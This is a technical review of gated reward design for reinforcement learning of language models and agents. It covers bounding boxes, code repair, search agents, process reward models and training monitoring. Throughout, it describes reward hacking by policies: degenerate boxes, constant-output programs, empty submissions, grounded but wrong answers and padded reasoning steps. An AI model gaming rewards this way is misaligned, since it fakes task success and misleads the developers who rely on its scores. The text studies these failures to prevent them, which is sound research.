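Separate normalisation also doesn't replace the gate in the group of four different boxes. With Hi-GAR's weights of 1 for IoU and 0.5 for coordinates, the ungated reversed box gets −0.10, and both honest boxes get positive values. With equal weights, the reversed box gets +0.77, slightly more than the best honest box.

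Another approach keeps the shaped term out of the normalisation. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) trains agents to fix programs that don't compile. The reward for a whole attempt is 0, 0.5 or 1, and an attempt that compiles through a shortcut gets at most 0.5. A strong language model also scores each step of the attempts that compile, but these scores only determine how an attempt's training signal is divided among its steps. A wrong step score can misdirect credit within an attempt, but it can't raise that attempt above another. The step scores also can't separate two attempts with equal rewards.

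### Gating step rewards in long tasks

Software agents may take dozens of steps before anyone can test their work, so designers often reward individual steps as well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained an agent to fix bugs in code repositories. The outcome reward has four levels:

- −2 if the agent never submits its work
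- −1 if it submits without changing the code
- 0 if its change fails the tests
- 10 if its change passes the tests

The agent also earns rewards for its individual steps, such as 0.1 for each correctly formatted action.

Adding these rewards together can favour an agent that never finishes. If formatting is the only step reward counted, an agent that takes 30 well-formatted steps without submitting earns −2 + 3 = 1, while an agent that submits a failed fix after 5 steps earns 0.5. Sun and colleagues' method, *gated reward accumulation*, counts the step rewards only if the outcome reward is at least 0. The first agent then earns −2 and the second still earns 0.5.

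The paper's text and formula disagree about what happens exactly at the threshold. An outcome of 0 opens the gate according to the text but closes it according to the formula. Every failed fix has an outcome of 0, so if the formula is right, only agents that pass the tests can earn step rewards. The introduction supports the text, since it describes the gate as blocking step rewards when the change is empty or missing. Anyone reproducing the method should check this in the code.

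The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Changed the code | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Then 100 steps, rewards added | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Then 75 steps, gated | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Then 100 steps, gated | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

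The gate prevented a collapse, but the agent didn't get better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2% of the problems both before and after gated training. After 75 steps, at least 71% of its attempts ended with a submission that changed nothing.

The outcome reward may explain these empty submissions. An empty submission earns −1, while not submitting earns −2. If the other three agents in a group never submit, the empty submission gets the full +1.73. The gate can't prevent this because it applies only to the step rewards, and the outcome reward also gives partial credit.

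### Soft gates

For boxes, the simplest soft gate multiplies the coordinate term by the IoU:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{IoU}}\,R_{\text{coord}} + 2\,R_{\text{bonus}}$$

This deals with the strip that just passes Hi-GAR's threshold. The strip matches the target's left, right and top edges exactly but covers only the top 51 units of the target's 200-unit height. The table compares the three versions of the reward.

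| Box | IoU | No gate | Hard gate at 0.01 | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sliver, 3 units tall | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Strip, 51 units tall | 0.255 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Shifted by 80 on both axes | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shifted by 60 on both axes | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shifted by 20 on both axes | 0.68 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.24 |

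The soft gate puts the sliver below all the honest boxes. It still ranks the strip slightly above the box shifted by 60, even though the shifted box has more overlap. But the coordinate term can now add at most half of the IoU, so a box can't outscore another well-formatted box that has more than 1.5 times its overlap. Under the hard gate, the sliver can outscore boxes with up to 26 times its overlap.

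Even with the soft gate, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies any difference in reward that remains. If the sliver is in a group with three boxes that miss the target and match no edge, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.52, as in the first example of this section, and the sliver again gets an advantage of +1.73. Removing the coordinate term wouldn't help, because most of the 0.02 comes from the IoU term. This may be acceptable, since a sliver on the right object is slightly better than a complete miss. A designer who disagrees would also have to withhold credit for very small overlaps, for example by setting any IoU below 0.1 to zero.

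### The search agent

The most detailed account of replacing a sum with a soft gate is Verma's description of his search agent. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, looks up passages and then answers a question. Its reward had five parts:

- *F1*, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words in the answer match those in the correct answer.
- *Grounding* rewards answers that the retrieved passages support.
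- *Cost* penalises each search.
- *Redundancy* penalises repeated or nearly identical queries.
- *Action validity* penalises malformed tool calls.

Verma first added these with fixed weights. In that run, mentioned earlier, exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score rose to about 0.50. Accuracy fell between steps 500 and 1,000. By then, the grounding score was around 88%, and the agent had cut its searches to about one per question. Around step 1,302, its responses became so long that they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he concluded that the reward was at fault.

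When the reward terms are added together, a wrong answer can still score fairly well. It can earn the grounding reward if the passages plausibly support it, and avoid the penalties if it took few searches. Verma argues that changing the weights would only change which combination of easily earned terms the policy exploits.

His repair was to multiply the four other terms by a gate that depends on F1:

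$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \cdot \text{aux}$$

Here aux is the weighted grounding reward minus the three weighted penalties, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, $\sigma(F_1)$ only rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so the gate is similar to multiplying by F1 and using smaller weights.

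Suppose grounding is worth 0.3 and there are no penalties. Under the sum, a grounded but completely wrong answer earns 0.3, more than an ungrounded answer with an F1 of 0.2. Under the gate, the wrong answer earns nothing and the ungrounded answer still earns 0.2.

Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. He then ran four ablations, which he describes in words rather than accuracies:

| Change to the gated reward or training | Verma's verdict |
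|---|---|
| F1 only, no other terms | Collapsed, with many useless searches |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but worse and declining |
| No Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy zigzagged |
| Constant in place of the gate | Worst of the four |

*Clip-Cov* is a technique that keeps the policy from settling too quickly on a few outputs.

In the second row, the policy didn't collapse even without a gate, which weakens the case that the sum caused the original collapse. The original run may have lacked Clip-Cov, which the ablation apparently kept. Verma concludes that the gate improves training quality but isn't needed to prevent collapse. In the last row, a constant multiplier did worse than the gate. This multiplier doesn't depend on correctness, so it only rescales the weights in the sum.

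Verma tried normalising the reward's components separately, using a method he developed independently but also called GDPO. None of its four versions beat the gated reward. He suspects the components were too closely related, because an agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers and spend more. However, one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against separate normalisation in general.

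All of this comes from one author's account of his own runs. Accuracy fell while the training score rose, which is good evidence of reward hacking, but the evidence that the gate stopped it is weaker. Verma also did not complete his tests of removing individual terms. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, he paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and he had not yet started the run without the redundancy term.

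#### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma gives two arguments for a smooth gate. The first is that a hard gate jumps from 0 to 1, which makes the reward non-differentiable and training unstable. But policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

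In the policy gradient, the reward $R(y)$ of an output $y$ is just a number that multiplies the derivative of the policy's log-probability of that output. The log-probability is smooth even when the reward jumps, so researchers can train models on pass-or-fail tests, and the hard gates in Hi-GAR and *ReCode* cause no mathematical difficulty.

Verma's second argument does hold. A smooth gate gives some credit to answers that are almost right. Suppose two answers both have an F1 of 0.4, only one is grounded, and grounding is worth 0.2. If a hard gate rewards grounding only when the answer is perfect, both earn 0.40. With Verma's gate, the grounded answer earns 0.448, so the policy can learn from the difference.

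The same property makes the soft gate less strict than it looks. Suppose four answers each have an F1 of 0.1 and one of them is grounded. The gate reduces the value of grounding from 0.2 to about 0.01, but under standard GRPO the grounded answer still gets an advantage of +1.73. When answers are equally bad, the soft gate therefore has almost no effect unless F1 is exactly zero. It mainly helps when answers differ in correctness, because it keeps grounding from outweighing that difference.

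A designer could combine the two forms by setting the gate to zero below a minimum F1 and increasing it gradually above that. This would stop nearly worthless answers from scoring higher than others on grounding alone. It would also remove more of the reward signal on hard questions, where a policy without a warm start may never reach the minimum.

### Which penalties belong behind the gate

Three of the four terms that Verma's gate controls are penalties, and closing the gate removes these too. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.02. Under the plain sum, a wrong answer with an F1 of 0 scores −0.02 after one search and −0.24 after twelve. With the gate, both score 0, so wrong answers carry no penalty for wasted searches, repeated queries or malformed calls. This is a risk because the agent in Verma's own F1-only run made many useless searches when nothing penalised them.

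Moving every penalty outside the gate would cause a different problem, because the agent could then earn more by giving up than by searching. Suppose it needs four searches to have a chance $p$ of a correct answer. Its expected reward under the sum is $p - 0.08$, and giving up without searching earns 0, so searching is worthwhile only if $p > 0.08$. With the gate, search penalties apply only when the answer is correct, so the expected reward is about $0.94p$, which is better than giving up whenever $p > 0$.

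The two kinds of penalty therefore need different treatment. An agent can avoid the cost of searching by not trying, so that penalty belongs behind the gate. An honest attempt doesn't need malformed calls or identical queries, so those penalties can stay outside:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} - \text{cost}) - \text{redundancy} - \text{malformed calls}$$

In a group where every answer is wrong, a clean search now scores the same as giving up, and a search that repeats a query scores lower. The policy may still learn to avoid searching if it often makes malformed calls by accident, so it should learn the call format first.

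Verma has not tested this version on the search agent, but he recommends a similar split for agents that use websites. He would always apply rewards and penalties for valid format, safety and repeated actions, and count efficiency only after success or verified progress.

Liu and colleagues tested a related combination on programming problems. They gave a length reward only to programs that passed every test, then added an ungated reward for running without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one and from 36.2% to 28.0% on another. But the average share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. A program can run without errors and still not solve the problem, so even a sensible ungated reward can make the policy worse at its main task.

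## When the gate stays closed, and what can replace it

The main drawback of a gate is that it can bring back the sparse reward signal that partial credit was meant to fix. Suppose 1% of a policy's rollouts pass the validity condition and the trainer samples groups of 16. In about 85% of groups ($0.99^{16}$), all 16 rollouts fail, so every shaped term is zero and the policy learns nothing from those terms.

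Even the 15% overstates what the shaped term contributes, because most of these groups contain exactly one passing rollout. If the ungated rewards tie, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its partial credit is 0.01 or 0.5, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. The trainer can compare the quality of valid outputs only in groups that contain at least two of them.

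| Rollouts that pass | Groups of 16 with at least one | Groups of 16 with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 48.5% |

The table assumes the same passing rate on every prompt. If the policy passes 10% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, but only 8% of groups contain a passing rollout.

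Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted the mathematics problems on which every sampled solution was wrong. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these made up 45.6% of the MATH dataset and 82.9% of the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Many trainers also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. When every solution in a group is wrong, only this penalty contributes to the update, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can make the policy lose what it had learned.

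Sampling more rollouts takes a lot of compute. If 1% of rollouts pass the gate, a group needs 299 for a 95% chance of containing a valid one. The trainer could instead discard groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward and sample new ones, but it would generate about 108 rollouts for each useful group of 16. Neither approach helps with prompts where the policy never passes.

A group also provides no signal when all its rollouts earn the same high reward, as in 137 of the 150 outcome-only steps described earlier. That case calls for a finer-grained reward rather than an easier gate.

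### Getting more rollouts through the gate

A designer should first find out why outputs fail, because the cause may have nothing to do with the reward. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from a few given ones. In the first run, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

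If the policy doesn't know the required format, supervised training on worked examples can help. Verma uses a few hundred solutions for this. In one such run of 313 steps, the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. But in this test the model sees the correct text before each token it predicts, so it can score well and still write invalid answers on its own. A better test is to sample complete outputs and count how many pass the gate. Supervised training is less reliable when the gate requires a correct answer, because a model can copy the form of a solution without being able to solve the problem.

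When the task itself is too hard, the designer can start with easier tasks. Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning earned zero reward for 156 steps because the model could never do the task. He now starts with tasks that the model sometimes solves and raises the difficulty as it improves. He also plans before each launch to stop the run early if no group contains both successes and failures.

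Agrawal and colleagues show how poorly a model can learn from hard problems alone. They trained their smaller model with GRPO on only the 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed on every attempt after one pass of training. Its accuracy averaged 14.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% after training on the full set. The hard set is also smaller, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

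Easy tasks can teach bad habits, though. A policy that draws boxes would naturally start with large objects, which a box around the whole image overlaps well. If it learns to draw that box every time, it would have to unlearn the habit on small objects.

The designer could also start with a loose gate and tighten it during training. When Ni and colleagues compared three thresholds, a strict one almost never rewarded the model, and a loose one taught it to draw oversized boxes. Raising the threshold gradually could provide reward early on, but the model may still learn to draw oversized boxes while the threshold is low.

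Suppose the policy has learned to draw a square with sides of 360 units around the 200 by 200 target, for an IoU of 0.31, which passes a threshold of 0.3. If the threshold jumps to 0.5, the sides can be at most 282 units, and every rollout may fail. A threshold of 0.35 allows sides of up to 338 units, which some rollouts may already satisfy. It seems safer to raise the threshold in small steps, and only while a reasonable share of rollouts still passes. Ni and colleagues compared fixed thresholds, so their results don't show whether such a schedule would work.

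### Credit for coming closer to valid

Another option is to reward invalid outputs for how close they come to being valid. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) did this for programs that read input and print an answer. In its benchmark, about 25% of failures produced no output, often because the program computed a value but never printed it. A pass-or-fail reward scores such a program the same as one with a syntax error.

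The functional score, $R_{\text{func}}$, rises in stages as a program parses, runs, prints something and passes tests. A second score, $R_{\text{sec}}$, comes from Bandit, a tool that scans code for security problems. The total reward is $R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$. The table gives the rewards for programs in which Bandit finds no problem.

| Program | $R_{\text{func}}$ | Total reward |
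|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something but passes no test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The ladder reopens the loophole that *Agnostics* found in its own reward. A program that only prints "0" earns at least 0.76, more than a genuine attempt that crashes. Suppose a genuine attempt passes every test with probability $p$, crashes with probability $q$ and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its expected functional score is $p + 0.2q + 0.6(1 - p - q)$, which exceeds the 0.6 for a wrong answer only if $p > q$. Under the *Agnostics* reward, the condition was $p > q/4$, so for the same crash rate, the ladder requires a success rate four times as high before genuine attempts score better than deliberately wrong answers.

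Sijwali and Saha's 1.3-billion-parameter policy was far from that point. After supervised training, its programs parsed on 45% of 20 test prompts and passed no tests. Its average functional score was therefore at most 0.27, whereas printing "0" every time would have earned 0.6.

The security score adds a smaller flaw. The evaluation counted every program as free of security problems, even those that didn't parse, so a program can earn 0.40 without parsing. This doesn't affect the ranking if every program gets the same amount. But a program that runs and prints a wrong answer would earn only 0.36 if its security score were zero, which is less than a program that doesn't parse can earn.

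Sijwali and Saha don't report a policy that exploited the ladder, but their pilot is too small to show whether policies would. One of three reinforcement learning variants raised the share of programs that parsed to 60%, and it passed at least one test on one prompt. The other two reduced the share that parsed to 15% and 25%. Sijwali and Saha left a comparison with a pass-or-fail reward for future work. Their reported rewards also don't fit the ladder. If 60% of programs parse and all are free of security problems, the average reward must be at least 0.47, but they report 0.41.

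A graded score is safer if it measures only validity and never exceeds the reward for a valid output. For example, the reversed box [400, 400, 600, 399] has its bottom edge 1 unit above its top edge. If closeness to validity scaled the coordinate credit, this box would keep almost all of its 0.375, and invalid boxes would again earn credit for their coordinates. A designer could instead give invalid boxes no coordinate credit and replace the flat format reward of 0.5 with one that rises towards 0.5 as the edges approach the right order. The reversed box would then earn just under 0.5, less than any well-formed box, and the model could still learn from a group of invalid boxes because those closer to the right order would earn more.

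This is harder for programs, because one that prints "0" already parses, runs and produces output. A designer could reward output only if it changes with the input. That would exclude constant answers, but a program that repeats its input would still pass.

### Step scores only when every rollout fails

Agrawal and colleagues looked for a training signal in groups of solutions where a correctness check provides none. Their method, VeriGate, applies its gate to whole groups. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO. If every solution is wrong, it uses a process reward model's scores for the individual reasoning steps. If every solution is right, it makes no reward-based update.

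In an all-wrong group, each step gets credit for its own score and for all later scores in the same solution. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then the value of step $j$ and its advantage are

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the step values in the group. The idea is that a good step should lead to other good steps.

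VeriGate almost reverses the gate in *ReCode*, which counts reasoning scores only for correct programs. Fan and colleagues wanted to stop the policy from learning to exploit the reward model on problems it couldn't solve, and VeriGate trains on those problems. Agrawal and colleagues argue that comparing steps within a group limits this danger. They prove that the advantages don't change if every step value in the group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor, so the policy gains nothing from a style that raises all its scores equally.

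The proof doesn't cover a trick that only one rollout uses. Suppose two wrong solutions each have two steps that score 0.5, and one of them adds four filler steps that score 0.15 each. The opening step has an advantage of +0.64 in the short solution and an undeserved +1.96 in the padded one, because the filler adds to that step's value. But the filler steps have negative advantages, from −0.25 to −1.24, so the trainer makes them less likely. It is therefore unclear whether padding would spread.

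The next table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy over the six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. A "whole-solution score" is the product of a solution's step scores, used as a single reward for that solution.

| Training signal | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Whole-solution score on every prompt | 10.0% |
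| Whole-solution score only when all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate has the strongest support in these results. Limiting the whole-solution score to all-wrong groups raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. The gate also helped VeriGate's own step credit. Mixing correctness and step scores on every prompt brought no consistent benefit at any weight tested.

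The evidence for VeriGate as a whole is weaker. Compared with GRPO, it raised mean accuracy by 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects biases in GRPO, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate without using any step scores.

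VeriGate reduced one sign of reward hacking, the gap between scores from the process reward model used in training and scores from an independent one. Solutions from the ungated whole-solution method averaged 0.508 on the training model and 0.033 on the independent one, while VeriGate's averaged 0.201 and 0.142. However, fewer than 2% of final answers were correct under either method, so the reasoning that the independent model rated higher had not led to more correct answers.

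The process reward model may also have more influence than the word "fallback" suggests. If 45.6% of prompts have no correct solution, it determines the update for all of those prompts, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that its biases can still affect those updates.

### Rewarding only the outcome

A designer can also avoid these problems by giving no partial credit. An outcome-only reward has no shaped terms for the policy to exploit and no gate to tune. Its remaining weakness is the correctness check.

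Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, in this way in 2025. A program earned 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they decided against partial rewards, such as credit for each test passed, because these could lead to reward hacking. For problems with many tests, they used the 15 hardest, judged by input length. *Open, Compact Code Generator* adds that the program had to pass the tests within 6 to 12 seconds, and says the strict rule was meant to keep the model from learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

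Credit per test can favour a useless program. If 12 of a problem's 15 tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" would earn 0.8, more than a genuine attempt that passes ten. Under DeepCoder's rule, both earn nothing.

DeepCoder's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. This shows that a strong model can improve without credit for each test passed, but not how partial credit would have performed. The starting model already solved about half of the benchmark, so it probably produced many groups with both right and wrong programs. Luo and colleagues also selected 24,000 training problems and removed any whose official solution failed the tests. A policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time would learn almost nothing from the same reward.

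Simple rewards can also be enough for locating objects on a screen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, trained models with 2 to 235 billion parameters to return the point to click. Apart from a format reward, the model earned 1 if the point was inside the target and 0 otherwise. They also tried denser rewards, which performed similarly, and kept the simple one.

They give no figures for this comparison and don't describe the denser rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. But the result makes sense for clicks, because any point inside a button works equally well. In Hi-GAR's task, the exact edges of the box matter, and a reward that checked only the box's centre could not distinguish a tight box from a loose one.

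### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an older way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied an agent that moves between states. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which could rise as the agent gets closer to a goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

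$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The theorem states that adding $F$ never changes the optimal policy, whatever potential the designer chooses. Multiplying the original reward by a positive number or adding a constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The 1999 paper shows that any other change may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

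The guarantee works because the extra rewards cancel. For an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so without discounting, an agent that travels in a loop gains no net extra reward. In a failure from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, because moving away carried no penalty. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of this kind to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

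For a language model, the starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, and $s_T$ is the finished output. If finished outputs have a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This value is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

For example, suppose the potential of a partly written record is the share of its four fields that are already right. A record with three right fields gains 0.25 three times, then loses 0.75 when it ends. One with a single right field gains 0.25, then loses 0.25. Both receive a total of zero from the shaping, so it doesn't reward the better record more.

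If the designer let finished outputs keep their potential, the total would be $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which is ordinary partial credit minus a constant. A lenient scorer would again reward the sentence about Kandahar, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Potential-based shaping is more useful for algorithms that learn from each step separately. Some of these learn *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that shaping produces the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential, so the designer's knowledge gives the agent a better starting point. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that shaping barely sped up learning for a humanoid robot, although its results depended less on how the designer scaled the reward terms.

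### When partial credit slows learning

Partial credit can do harm even if it ranks every output correctly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how policy-gradient training shifts probability between outputs. They used a simplified policy that gives each output $y$ a score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the outputs share no features, the logit changes at the rate

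$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \bar{r}\right]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. An output therefore gains quickly if its reward is above average and the policy already produces it often.

Suppose a fully correct output has a probability of 0.1% and earns 1, a half-correct one has a probability of 10% and earns 0.5, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.051. The logit of the half-correct output grows at 0.1 × 0.449 = 0.0449, and that of the correct output at 0.001 × 0.949 ≈ 0.00095, about 47 times more slowly. If the wrong outputs are spread over many possibilities, the correct output becomes less likely at first.

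Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, where the gradient almost vanishes, and escaping can take much longer than reaching the best output directly. Giving the mediocre output the lowest reward instead makes the reward less accurate, but the policy then moves straight towards the best output and can learn faster.

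They classify reward errors by this effect:

- **Harmful errors** can overvalue a bad output so much that it beats the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A smaller error can also do harm if it gives a common bad output an above-average reward, because the policy may stall there.
- **Benign errors** have little effect, either because the policy almost never produces the output or because its reward stays below average and so attracts no probability.
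- **Beneficial errors** give a low reward to a mediocre output that the policy produces more often than the best one.

By this account, closing the gate on a useful but mediocre output can sometimes help, and an audit of selection error can miss a problem. For example, a reward of 1 for right outputs, 0.5 for half-right ones and 0 for the rest has zero selection error but may still make the policy stall.

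Shang and colleagues tested whether ranking accuracy is more informative when it ignores some harmless errors. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, then compared the usual ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't count a mistake if the worse output's reward is below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

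The theory also has limits that matter for sparse rewards. It assumes exact gradients, so even a correct output with a probability of 0.1% contributes to every update. In real training, only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples would contain that output, and an outcome-only reward would provide no signal in the rest. The main proof also assumes that outputs share no features. If a half-right output resembles the right one, learning it can make the right one more likely. A record with one wrong field may be a step towards a perfect record, but a program that prints "0" probably isn't a step towards a working one.

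Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on a real language model by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving either 0.5 for each instruction it followed or 1 only if it followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, either reward tended to work.

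Some pairs of instructions were exceptions. The model learned both instructions quickly from partial credit even though one was much easier at the start, and the all-or-nothing reward could fail on such pairs. A designer therefore can't choose between the two rewards from the starting success rates alone.

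## Monitoring training and judging whether the gate helped

A gate that passes every test before training can still fail later, because the policy changes and produces outputs nobody tested. The designer needs logs that show this early. To find out whether the gate helped, the designer also needs to compare the gated reward with other versions of the reward.

### What to log at each step

Five measurements cover most of the failures described so far:

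1. each reward term separately, before and after the gate
2. the share of rollouts that pass the gate
3. the share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward
4. the number of rollouts just above the gate's threshold, and the shaped reward they earn
5. a held-out score that the reward does not use

**Reward terms.** Changes in a small reward term can be hard to see in the total. Zhu and colleagues logged Hi-GAR's reward terms over one 156-step run. The average total was 0.335 higher in the last ten steps than in the first ten. After weighting, the bonus accounted for 0.265 of this increase, coordinate accuracy for 0.039, IoU for 0.028 and format for 0.004. The coordinate term makes up only about 6% of the total, so a plot of the total would barely show a policy exploiting it.

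Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a separate log entry for each reward function. But if the designer writes the whole gated reward as one function, the log shows only the sum. The values before the gate need their own entry, because they show how much credit the gate withholds. If the gate never withholds any, it can't have caused any improvement.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often Hi-GAR's gate was open, but their logs give a range. The average IoU in the first step was 0.756. A rollout that fails the gate has an IoU of at most 0.01, so at least 75% of rollouts in that step must have passed. About 97% had the right format, which is probably the upper limit on the pass rate. The gate may therefore have closed on 3% to 25% of rollouts.

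verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers GRPO training for diffusion models, gives a persistent share of tied groups above 0.5 as an example of a warning sign. It also recommends tracking the average spread of rewards within groups, which typically falls first. Neither number shows whether the outputs in a tied group all failed or all succeeded. These cases need different remedies, so a designer should log them separately.

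Outputs within a group can also differ in their ungated terms while every shaped term is zero, so tied groups need to be counted separately for the shaped terms. The training library swift logs the spread of each reward function, but calculates it across all outputs rather than within groups. If every output passes on half the prompts and none passes on the other half, this spread is large even though every group ties.

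For Hi-GAR, a designer could count the boxes whose IoU is just above the threshold, between 0.01 and 0.05. This count should fall as the policy improves. If it rises instead, and the boxes' edges become more accurate, the policy has probably learned to draw slivers.

**Held-out score.** If the reward is based on IoU, IoU on new test images still measures what the policy was trained to raise. A better check would use a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as asking people whether the box marks the described object. Exact-match accuracy was such a measure for Verma's search agent.

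Output length is also worth logging, and both libraries log it by default. The number of boxes, steps or cited reasons usually needs a separate counter. In the access-rule experiments, the policy cited more features without writing longer explanations.

The table lists the main warning signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped terms rise, held-out score falls | The policy earns partial credit without doing the task | High-reward outputs that do badly on the held-out score |
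| Pass rate near zero | The condition is too strict, or outputs are cut off or badly formatted | A sample of rejected outputs |
| Outputs crowd just above the threshold | The policy has learned to meet the condition with minimal effort | Whether these outputs are of any use |
| Output length or count rises | Extra items or repeated steps earn credit | Whether adding filler to a fixed output raises its reward |
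| Pass rate near 100%, held-out score flat or falling | The gate accepts a common type of bad output | A random sample of passing outputs |

These signs can have innocent explanations. A model that learns to solve harder problems may need longer answers, for example.

### Designing a fair comparison

A designer who wants to know whether the gate helped should train four versions of the reward:

| Version | What comparing it with the gated reward shows |
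|---|---|
| Gate on | (the version under test) |
| Gate off, same weights | Whether the condition matters |
| Shaped terms removed | Whether gated partial credit is better than none |
| Gate off, shaped terms reweighted | Whether a smaller weight would work as well |

For the last version, the designer could choose a weight that gives the same average partial credit at the start of training as the gate does. If the gate initially removes 20% of Hi-GAR's coordinate credit, the matching weight is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

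All four versions should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, in the same order, for the same number of steps. The designer should compare them on the held-out score rather than the training reward, because closing the gate lowers the training reward even if the outputs are identical.

Zhu and colleagues' ablation covers only part of this design. It compares the gate on and off, but the version with IoU alone removes both the bonus and the coordinate term, so it can't isolate what the coordinate term contributes. The ablation also has no reweighted version, though Verma's constant multiplier for the search agent comes closer to one.

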